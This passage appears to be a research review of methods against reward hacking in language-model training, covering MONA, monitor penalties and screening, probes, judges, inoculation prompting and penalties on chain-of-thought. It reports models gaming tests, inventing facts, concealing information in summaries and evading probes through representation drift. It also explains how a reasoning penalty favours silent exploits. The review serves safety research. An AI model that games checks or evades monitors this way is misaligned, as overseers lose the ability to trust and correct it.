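Training can reinforce a step for the later rewards it makes possible, even if each step is scored. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If passing the tests earns a reward, training credits some of it to the test-writing step, and the agent learns to write easy tests, even when a process reward model has checked that each test is correct.

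*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that gives actions no credit for their later results. The method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, reinforces each action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, which can be a person or a model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

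### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as flattering a user. In multi-step reward hacking, it gets a high total reward by following an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response that it can react to.

Writing easy tests and then bad code is a multi-step hack, because easy tests bring no extra reward if the code is good, and bad code fails demanding tests. Farquhar and colleagues consider such hacks harder to detect than single-step ones, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one and a long strategy can lead to situations no person has seen before.

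### The two objectives

At time t the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …],

where r is the proxy reward for a step and the discount γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number:

r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ).

Here A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task go well. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's ratings of each step.

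To apply MONA, developers let the agent finish its task as usual, split the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary update on those steps. This forbids no behaviour, so any multi-step hack is still allowed, but its early steps get no credit for the eventual payoff.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better on its objective by controlling that quantity directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that a diagram of causes allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the action, through the quantity, to something the objective counts. For the theorem, number the states so that action aᵢ leads directly to state sᵢ, which determines the reward rᵢ and the approval Aᵢ. Then:

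- an ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from sᵢ and rᵢ to the end of the task;
- a MONA agent has one over sᵢ, rᵢ and Aᵢ, but over no later state or reward.

The proof traces how an action can affect the rewards that count in training. An action influences all later states, and under ordinary training each of those states affects a reward that counts. Under MONA, only rᵢ and Aᵢ count, and later states don't affect either of them.

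The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the model does. A model that acquired a stable character elsewhere in training might pursue hacks that this objective doesn't encourage. The same network also chooses every action, so a habit that training reinforces at one step could appear at another.

### The camera gridworld

The simplest of the three test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row is aimed at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The proxy reward gives 1 point for each box and deducts 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole or after 50 steps. But if the agent first blocks the camera's line of sight with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole undetected. The true objective,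 which the agent never receives, gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

If the honest route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the honest route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 on both the proxy reward and the true objective. The hack earns 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 on the true objective but 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 in proxy reward, so ordinary training selects for the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues based MONA's approval on a policy that is optimal for the true objective. An action's approval is the reward this honest policy would earn from the state the action leads to. After a first move towards the hole, the honest policy needs 5 more steps and would earn 0.95. If it needed 8 more steps after a first move towards blocking the camera, it would earn 0.92.

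| First move | Immediate reward | Approval | MONA total | Proxy reward for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the hole | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Towards blocking the camera | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.80 |

The hack's two points arrive too late to count towards MONA's total, so the honest move scores higher, but only by 0.03. Errors in the approval can easily reverse such a small margin. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the fully short-sighted agent performed the intended behaviour less consistently.

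To compensate for noisy approval, developers can let the agent optimize several steps of real reward before the approval takes over. Even with very noisy approval, some planning horizon gave good performance without hacking. A horizon long enough to contain the whole exploit (20 steps in the example) brought the hacking back. In a variant where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it could safely plan further ahead. A developer who doesn't know the length of the shortest hack has to guess a conservative horizon.

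The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, with ten runs for each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, published in March 2026, gives the final rates:

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Puts one box in the hole as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath calculated these rates from data that the original team had released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training.

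Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always hacked, to test whether MONA had produced this result only because the agent never found the hack. Training with MONA removed the hacking, and the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed from scratch.

Exploitation stopped in this environment, and performance on the true objective was nearly perfect. But the approval came from a policy optimized for the true objective, which a developer usually cannot compute.

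### Two tasks for language models

The other two environments use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and have two steps each. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the agent writes ten tests for a problem and then a solution. A second copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The solution's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score counts a tenth as much as the solution's reward. Because the model could already solve most of these problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

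After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its solution returned the input unchanged. It later switched to solutions that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a solution that sorted the list. Across ten seeds, the MONA agent earned less proxy reward than the ordinary agent but did better on held-out tests of the true objective. Both agents tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

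The ordinary agent's tests had already narrowed at around step 300 to 400, while its code was still improving. At that stage, a developer who looked only at the code would have had little reason for concern.

MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests but didn't add one to write demanding tests. Ten copies of a correct, trivial test would still get full marks for the first step, and trivial tests are easier to get right. The MONA agent didn't drift toward trivial tests during the experiment, but its reward would not have discouraged it from doing so.

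In the loan task, the agent summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. A monitor penalises summaries that mention a personal characteristic the decision should ignore. In the artificial data, this characteristic always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time.

The monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 under both methods, but the ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using the characteristic. Its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed the characteristic and left the rest of the application alone. MONA scored about as high as is possible using the finances alone, and the same change made almost no difference to its score. The researchers ran each method with five seeds.

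The exploit also became harder for another model to use. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the copy scored nearly as well as the agent. By the end, the agent's advantage had grown to roughly half its reward, because the agent had learned to read its own summaries in a way the copy could not. Someone using the untrained copy to check the summaries would have recovered less of the hidden information as training went on.

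In an April 2025 update to the paper, the team added that it had accidentally rewarded mentions of the characteristic in one experiment instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent concealed the characteristic anyway. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention it before this training, so the monitor's penalty probably did not cause the concealment.

The update also describes an auction task with inconclusive results. Farquhar and colleagues had expected ordinary training to make two bidders collude and MONA to prevent it, but the bidders never settled into collusion under either method.

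### Exploits that fit inside one step

MONA does not protect against flattery, because a flattering reply is rewarded immediately. The programming agent could likewise hack within its second step alone, by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. MONA does not prevent this either, but an ordinary length penalty discourages it by deducting a full point for 500 extra characters, as much as the agent gets for passing every test.

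Many exploits in current language-model training earn their reward in a single step, so MONA has no later reward to remove. In *Steering RL Training*, for example, the model wrote one answer, including any replacement for run_tests(), and received one reward. Developers could ask for the answer in several parts and score them separately, but this would discourage the exploit only if the replacement function looked bad to the overseer.

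The size of a step is therefore part of the constraint. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. Steps may need to be short for a very capable system, though nobody knows how short.

The theorem also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to control the approval. A persuasive but useless action gets the same approval as a useful one if the overseer can't tell them apart. Developers can ask the agent to explain why an action will help, which gives the overseer more to go on but also gives the agent another way to mislead. The agent only has an incentive to influence the current rating, since it gains nothing by preparing the overseer to approve of something later.

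An agent can also complete a multi-step hack that it began by accident. If the camera is already blocked and one box is in the hole, pushing in the second box earns a point immediately, and only low approval could discourage the agent from doing it. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole sequence, but because these accidents are possible, there can be no general proof that MONA rules out long hacks.

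### Approval based on observed outcomes

Predicting how useful an action will be is difficult, so developers may be tempted to test it by experiment. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan task by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and using the resulting reward as the summary's approval.

Multi-step hacking returned. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen copy towards the rewarded decision, and changing the applicant's characteristic again changed the decisions. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self because the second model was frozen, but it could still learn how the frozen copy would react.

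The researchers list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer sets the approval | What training can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Actions that only look helpful to the overseer |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The same, across a wider range of plans |
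| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Finishes the task and uses the result | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Any hack that also works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the result | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

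A prediction market may not be a safe choice, even though it only makes predictions. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden information, correctly expect a high reward and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

The main language-model experiments used the second method, and the loan experiment with the frozen copy resembles the fourth. The rest of the ranking is based on argument rather than experiments.

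### Approval from a trained classifier

In practice, developers would probably train a model to give the approval. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox with two simple classifiers, one predicting the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The approval for an action is the first probability minus the second.

In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. None of the other runs with learned approval returned to strong hacking, and most failed at the task.

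This result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the 91.5% hacking rate for ordinary training comes from the original runs of about a million steps, roughly 650 times as long. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has had little chance to discover how to block a camera. Most settings also had only one seed. Heath acknowledges these limits and notes that longer training might lead to either competence or hacking.

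The classifiers are imperfect proxies. An agent trained for longer could find actions that they wrongly rate as honest, much as policies found empty sentences that process reward models rated highly.

### Good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players first took for a blunder. Move 37, as it is known, turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. MONA holds back both brilliant and harmful plans when the overseer doesn't understand them, much as a KL penalty holds back both rare discoveries and rare exploits.

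How much performance is lost depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert policy would earn, the MONA policy earns at least as much proxy reward as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the MONA policy. The method may therefore outperform imitation, because at each step the agent can choose a better action than the expert would have. Both results assume perfect optimization and exact approval.

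In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author and head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, accepted that stopping hacks the overseer can't recognise also means giving up some creative strategies. He thought a better-informed overseer could recover much of the loss, and that the first step was to have the overseer read the agent's explanation of its plan.

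Shah also speculated that for current models an overseer's approval might improve capabilities overall, though the paper did not test this. Ordinary training has to infer from one final reward which of many actions deserved credit, while an overseer can praise the tests and criticise the code separately. Such feedback would require much more human input.

### Whether to use MONA on current systems

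In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended against training the systems of the time with MONA. Those systems posed limited risks, and developers could still expect to notice and correct reward hacking, so they advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They also warned against combining a monitor's penalty with ordinary multi-step training unless the developer is willing to accept hidden reasoning.

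Shah was less cautious in the 2026 interview. He said that training on long sequences of actions had only recently become common and that it was unclear how much multi-step hacking it caused. He thought it "quite plausible that this should be used now" if such hacking became a big problem. This was his personal view, not Google DeepMind's.

The team has not formally withdrawn its earlier advice. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes MONA as a way to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks that an overseer couldn't detect, but doesn't recommend for or against using it on current models. The original language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, so they are weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of actions before receiving a reward.

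## Discarding or penalising outputs that a monitor flags

A monitor can flag an exploit that earns reward within a single answer, which MONA cannot do. It checks the finished text or the model's internal activations, and developers either penalise the answers it flags or exclude them from the training update.

### How each response changes an update

In the test-overwriting experiment from *Steering RL Training*, a correct answer earns 3 points, and usable code earns another 0.5 whether or not it is correct. A hack that the monitor misses earns 3.5. A flagged hack is penalised 3 points, leaving 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong answer.

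Suppose the model writes 16 answers to one problem: four correct, four hacks and eight wrong. The monitor flags all four hacks. With the penalty, each hack has an advantage of about −0.58, so the update makes hacks less likely. With screening, GRPO compares only the other twelve answers, so the hacks don't affect the update.

If none of the answers is correct, every answer earns 0.5 and has an advantage of zero, so the penalty has no more effect than screening. A penalty of this size therefore discourages hacking only on problems that the model sometimes solves.

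### Exact labels

*Steering RL Training* first used a monitor that made no mistakes. It ran all answers against the real tests and flagged those that failed them but passed their own test functions. Over 200 steps and three seeds, penalties kept hacking at about 0% on the evaluation problems, while screening let it reach 0.9%. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

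The hack rate rose above zero despite the screening because the label was too narrow. It does not count an answer as a hack if the answer overwrites the test function but also solves the problem, so that answer stays in the update and earns the full reward. Training then reinforces the overwriting along with the solution. If the model later overwrites the function on a problem it can't solve, the answer is a hack. Attempts to overwrite the function kept increasing even though the monitor removed every complete hack.

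The same researchers later ran the experiment for 400 steps with ten seeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that hacking broke out in four of the ten runs with exact screening, so the original 0.9% made the method look better than it is.

A label that covered every overwrite would have removed these answers too. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can hack only by editing one of two files, so a program can detect hacking by comparing the files before and after, without knowing the correct answer. The researchers took a model that had learned to hack from contaminated training examples and deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points from a one-point reward whenever it hacked.

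Hacking fell below 20%, and the true reward improved throughout training. Larger penalties suppressed hacking faster, although even under the largest, a detected hack still earned 0.25 points, more than a failed answer did. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated also fell, from 38% to 15%, as the penalty increased.

### Honest answers that teach hacking

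Even when the labels are exact, the answers that pass the filter can teach a model to hack. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test, which an answer could pass only by treating the test's input as a special case. With a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests anyway, the model hacked in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, using a language model judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 examples.

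The researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples in two ways. When they kept the prompt that had encouraged hacking in the examples, the model hacked less on new problems of the same kind. When they removed it, the model hacked significantly more than before training, although every answer it learned from was honest.

This is probably because fine-tuning makes the whole example more likely, including the reasoning before the answer. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the model considered adding a condition to work around the incorrect tests, then wrote correct code. Without the encouraging prompt, training taught the model to reason this way about ordinary problems, and it sometimes acted on that reasoning.

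Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same examples to check whether the effect depended on hidden patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini. After training, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when trained on examples that kept the original prompt, so patterns specific to one model cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers did not train on the answers without their reasoning, which would have been a more direct test.

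Screening during reinforcement learning normally leaves the prompt unchanged, and hacking fell when the experiment left it unchanged. The experiment therefore doesn't predict that screening will backfire, but it does show that a dataset without exploits can teach them. A monitor that checks only final answers would miss the problem, although penalising a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide it.

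### Realistic monitors

Exact labels are rarely available, so Wong and colleagues tested monitors that a developer could build. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks without a chain of thought, with ten seeds per setting.

| Task | What earns reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the test function |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing only with the patient's mistaken suggestion | Agreeing with the patient |
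| Biography | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that are true, and writing quality | Inventing facts |

One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. For the programming task, the researchers trained it on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. The other monitor was the language model Qwen3 235B, used as a judge. Its prompt described the evaluation and reward hacking in general but did not mention the loophole.

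In the programming task, most runs still ended in hacking with a 3-point penalty from either monitor. Compared with before training, the model was slightly better at solving problems after training with the judge and slightly worse after training with the probe. Training without the loophole gave a much better result than either.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The researchers then built artificial monitors by flipping a random share of the exact labels. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

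Comparing average rewards explains the result at 90%. A hack has a 90% chance of being caught and keeping 0.5 points, and a 10% chance of earning 3.5:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.80.

When hacking typically breaks out, the model solves about 35% of problems. If the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of all honest attempts, an honest attempt earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Trying to solve the problem therefore yields more reward than hacking. At 70% accuracy, hacking yields more, at 1.40 compared with 0.65 for trying. That monitor performed well only in the sense that it did no worse than the real monitors, under which most runs hacked.

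The same calculation shows how large a penalty needs to be. Let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed, r the share of hacks that the monitor catches, and f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. With 3 points for a correct answer, trying pays better than hacking when

penalty > 3(1 − s) / (r − f).

The table applies this to monitors from the programming task, with s = 35%. The error rates for the real monitors come from a test run on stored answers before training.

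| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 4.7% | 2.4 |

The 3-point penalty was too small for the probe and marginally too small for the Qwen judge, even before the model had adapted to either. A penalty that is large enough on average can also be too small on hard problems. With the 90% monitor, hacking still earns more reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. This may be why the model hacked in one of three runs with such a monitor in *Steering RL Training*. The researchers noticed that hacks there earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 that a wrong answer usually earns, and suggested raising the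 penalty to 4 points. Hacks would then earn −0.1 on average, but honest answers would also lose more reward when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

The probe and the 70% monitor need almost the same penalty, so their starting error rates can't explain a difference between them. Any difference depends on whether their errors follow a pattern. A model can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing in its answer makes them more likely. But if a monitor regularly misses a certain kind of hack, that kind gets more reward than the others, and training makes it more common. The monitor then catches a smaller share of hacks, so r falls and the original penalty is no longer large enough.

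Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same distinction in a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks. Random errors multiply the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which for a monitor is r − f. Models often tolerate such errors well. One reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. But tolerance varies, and another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

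Errors with a pattern can do far more harm than random ones, even if they are rare at first. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals and built specific faults into the reward check. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. The model had started writing Python-like code followed by a made-up output. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. If a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

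Wrongly rejecting correct answers was less harmful in these experiments. When the check rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and eventually reached about the same accuracy as in clean training. This suggests that a monitor's systematic misses are more dangerous than its systematic false alarms, provided the model has some way to do honest work without triggering the alarms.

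*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) concludes that a reward check combined with a monitor is a new reward. It is usually better than the old one but still imperfect, and training still maximises it. Treated as a constraint, the monitor leaves a permitted region that contains every exploit that it misses or that still increases reward after the penalty.

### How monitored models changed

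Hacks came with more explanation under the Qwen judge than in unmonitored runs. With the judge, a section explaining the code followed 29% of hacks and labelled test output appeared in 21%, compared with 5% for each without a monitor. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often, although its instructions said not to trust explanations. But each feature was only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so neither accounts for much of its decline.

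Using a different judge as a check gave little protection. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used for training fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. The judges seem to share weaknesses. Wong and colleagues think stronger judges or better prompts might reduce the overlap.

With the probe, the model changed in two stages. It first wrote hacks that the probe would have missed even at the start of training. After hacking had become common, the model's activations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have with the original model's activations. This change, which the researchers call representation drift, was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and a nearby one. Training exposed the model only to the penalty, not to the probe's inner workings.

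The activations changed in one run even though no hacking emerged. The probe in that run had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. By step 400 it flagged almost none. The researchers then tested it on stored examples of hacks and found that the share it caught had dropped from 89% to 48%. This change wasn't visible in the outputs, and the falling number of flags looked like success.

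A probe trained on the exploit itself works better. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the same seeds and the probe as a penalty. No hacking broke out and there was no drift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift returned and was as large as with the original probe. To get this protection, developers must first let a model learn the exploit, and the researchers doubt that repeating the same seeds would be affordable in large-scale training.

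This also helps explain an apparent conflict with *Steering RL Training*, where a probe with 80% accuracy did better than an artificial monitor with 90%. That probe was trained on hacks from the same environment. Each setting also had only three seeds, and the runs were half as long.

### Choosing how strongly to intervene

Wong and colleagues varied the form of the intervention, the penalty size and the monitor's threshold in the programming task. They also tried different judges and easier problems.

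| Choice | Options compared | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Screening, a fixed penalty, or a penalty proportional to the monitor's score | Stronger forms suppressed more hacking; screening prevented drift with probes but brought no benefit with judges |
| Weight | Penalty of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct answer | Half weight did not suppress hacking; double weight with a proportional penalty made 40% of runs collapse |
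| Threshold | Settings that catch more or fewer hacks | Settings that caught few hacks did not suppress hacking |
| Judge | Four language models | The model solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B |
| Difficulty | Problems that the model initially solved 20%, 38% or 49% of the time | Without a monitor, all runs hacked on the hardest set and 60% on the easiest |

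A weak penalty can fail even if the model never evades the monitor, because hacking still increases the total reward. A strong penalty can become the main thing that training optimises. The researchers measured the penalty's relative strength by dividing its average over the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. A higher ratio went with fewer hacked runs (a correlation of −0.65) but also somewhat more representation drift.

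The collapsed runs are the extreme case. If the monitor penalises most of the answers in a group, including honest ones, an unflagged empty or trivial answer gets the highest reward among the failures. GRPO reinforces that answer, and soon the model writes little else. In some runs it returned a line of code that made no attempt at the problem. This is displacement too, since the model stops hacking the tests and exploits the monitor instead. Only 12 of the project's 670 training runs collapsed, two of them for a different reason.

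Screening failed in one run from *Steering RL Training* after the monitor became less accurate and began to discard more than half of the answers. Correct answers were rare among those that remained, so the few hacks the monitor missed had a large influence on each update, and hacking became the dominant behaviour within a few steps. But at the same monitor accuracy, screening left performance about 2.3 percentage points higher than a penalty did, because an honest answer flagged by mistake is dropped from the update instead of penalised.

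A threshold set on unrelated data can produce very different error rates from the intended ones. At a setting meant to give 10% false alarms, the programming probe flagged 40% of honest programming answers and caught 88% of hacks. A stricter setting, meant to give 1% false alarms, caught only 13% of hacks. By the penalty formula with s at 35%, the first setting would need a penalty of about 4 points and the second about 16.

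Tests on stored answers poorly predicted which judge would work best. GLM 5.1 scored 85.2% accuracy before training and Qwen3 235B scored 85.7%, but GLM's accuracy fell less during training. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen but hurt GLM, so extra reasoning does not reliably help.

### Easier problems

Problem difficulty directly affects the incentive to hack. When a model solves more problems honestly, s rises and the model gains less from hacking. On the easiest set, hacking started about 70 steps later in the runs where it appeared, and the trained models solved about 4 percentage points more test problems.

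The researchers continued the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps to see whether hacking had only been delayed. Neither hacking nor performance changed significantly. For the runs that had not hacked by step 400, this is better evidence that hacking was prevented than a short trial could give, but it doesn't show what would happen if training then moved on to harder problems.

Giving partial credit for each test passed had a much smaller effect. Hacking appeared slightly later than with all-or-nothing rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking eventually became about as common.

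### Results in medicine and biography

Wong and colleagues combined the most promising choices and applied them to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, screened with probes, and used a stronger model as the judge.

In the medical task, the original probe made no difference. The improved probe reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points without lowering performance. Both reduced hacking to the rate found in a model trained without the incentive to agree with patients.

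Even the improved medical probe was a weak classifier. It caught 75% of hacks in the test data but also flagged 48% of honest answers, so screening must have discarded many good answers. A high false-alarm rate may be acceptable for screening if enough honest answers remain to learn from, but it would be much more harmful with a penalty.

The biography results were less consistent. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. Detail measures the number of facts, and accuracy measures the share of those facts that a reference text supports.

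| Training | Detail | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Detail not counted double | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counted double, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 percentage points, though accuracy stayed well below the 0.49 that the model reached when detail did not count double. The improved probe cut hacking by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of invented biographies in the data used to prepare it but about 30% of those that appeared as hacking began. Easier problems and screening, which had helped elsewhere, made the probe's results slightly worse here.

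The performance measure in this task is misleading. It adds the three scores with equal weight and subtracts a small penalty for overly simple writing. The unmonitored model invents most of its facts but scores 1.46, compared with 1.25 for the model trained with the improved judge, so a developer who looked only at the total would choose the unmonitored model.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance, and they recommend monitoring in addition to careful environment design. All their results come from one small model and involve known loopholes.

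### Inoculation prompting and recontextualization

Developers can use a monitor to discard or penalise the model's outputs. With inoculation prompting, they instead leave the reward unchanged and add an instruction to the training prompts, telling or allowing the model to use the exploit. They remove the instruction after training. This way, the model can learn to hack when told to rather than in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for the bad behaviour outside the prompts that the model normally receives.

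Inoculation prompting has worked well in supervised fine-tuning. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on programming answers that hard-coded the expected test results. The model then did the same in 96.3% of its answers to new problems. When the researchers put an inoculation prompt before the bad examples and mixed in some clean ones, the rate was 4.9%.

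But the model had still learned the behaviour. When a user typed a version of the inoculation prompt, the model hard-coded 75.6% of its answers. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users can't type, and removed the token after training. After that, the model hard-coded 29.7% of the time when given the English prompt, about as often as the original model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, still did so 73.7% of the time, though it had followed the prompt 96.9% of the time before any training. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour behind an input that users can't reach rather than deleting it.

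Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Steering RL Training*, some inoculated runs hacked little once the prompt was gone, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that described the loophole in detail gave the best protection but also damaged coding performance the most. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation almost eliminated hacking after the researchers removed the instruction, but the true reward dropped early in training and recovered only partly. The drop probably occurred because a model with permission to hack can earn its reward without practising the real task.

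In that experiment, prompting the model not to hack preserved even less of its ability than penalties based on the file comparison did. A strict instruction against changing the tests suppressed hacking but reduced the true reward to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%.

Developers may also want inoculation to stop a model that hacks in training from misbehaving more widely. Anthropic has used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure against this wider misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. A model can show no wider misbehaviour and still hack its coding tasks, so that result is not evidence that the hacking has stopped.

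In recontextualization, a model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages the exploit, and is then trained on them as if they were responses to a prompt that permits it. The aim is to teach the model to behave honestly even when the prompt would allow cheating. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse in their experiment with honest answers, which they generated under a prompt that encouraged hacking and then used for training without that prompt. Hacking rose, which supports the idea that a mismatch between the two prompts affects what a model learns, but doesn't show that recontextualization works equally well. Developers who reuse a model's old answers as training data therefore need to know which prompt produced them.

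## Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

A monitor that reads outputs has to recognise an exploit from the finished work, but a model sometimes states the exploit openly in its chain of thought. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning changes only as far as it helps the model reach a rewarded answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reasoning may therefore reveal things that training punishes in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. This makes it tempting to penalise the reasoning as well.

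Developers may also penalise what a model writes in its reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) mention customers who prefer tidy reasoning and possible demands from regulators. A process reward model also penalises this writing if it gives low scores to steps that mention a shortcut.

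### The same exploit with and without a mention

The penalty depends on the model's written reasoning, but the exploit's reward comes from its actions. Suppose an exploit earns 3 points, honest work earns 1 on average, and developers deduct 2.5 whenever the reasoning mentions the exploit.

| | Reasoning mentions the exploit | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the exploit | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 3 |
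| Model works honestly | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 1 |

The silent exploit has the highest reward in the table. A larger penalty would lower the rewards for responses that mention the exploit, but the silent exploit would still earn 3. The penalty also applies when a model notices the loophole, says so and decides against using it, which is reasoning most developers would like to see.

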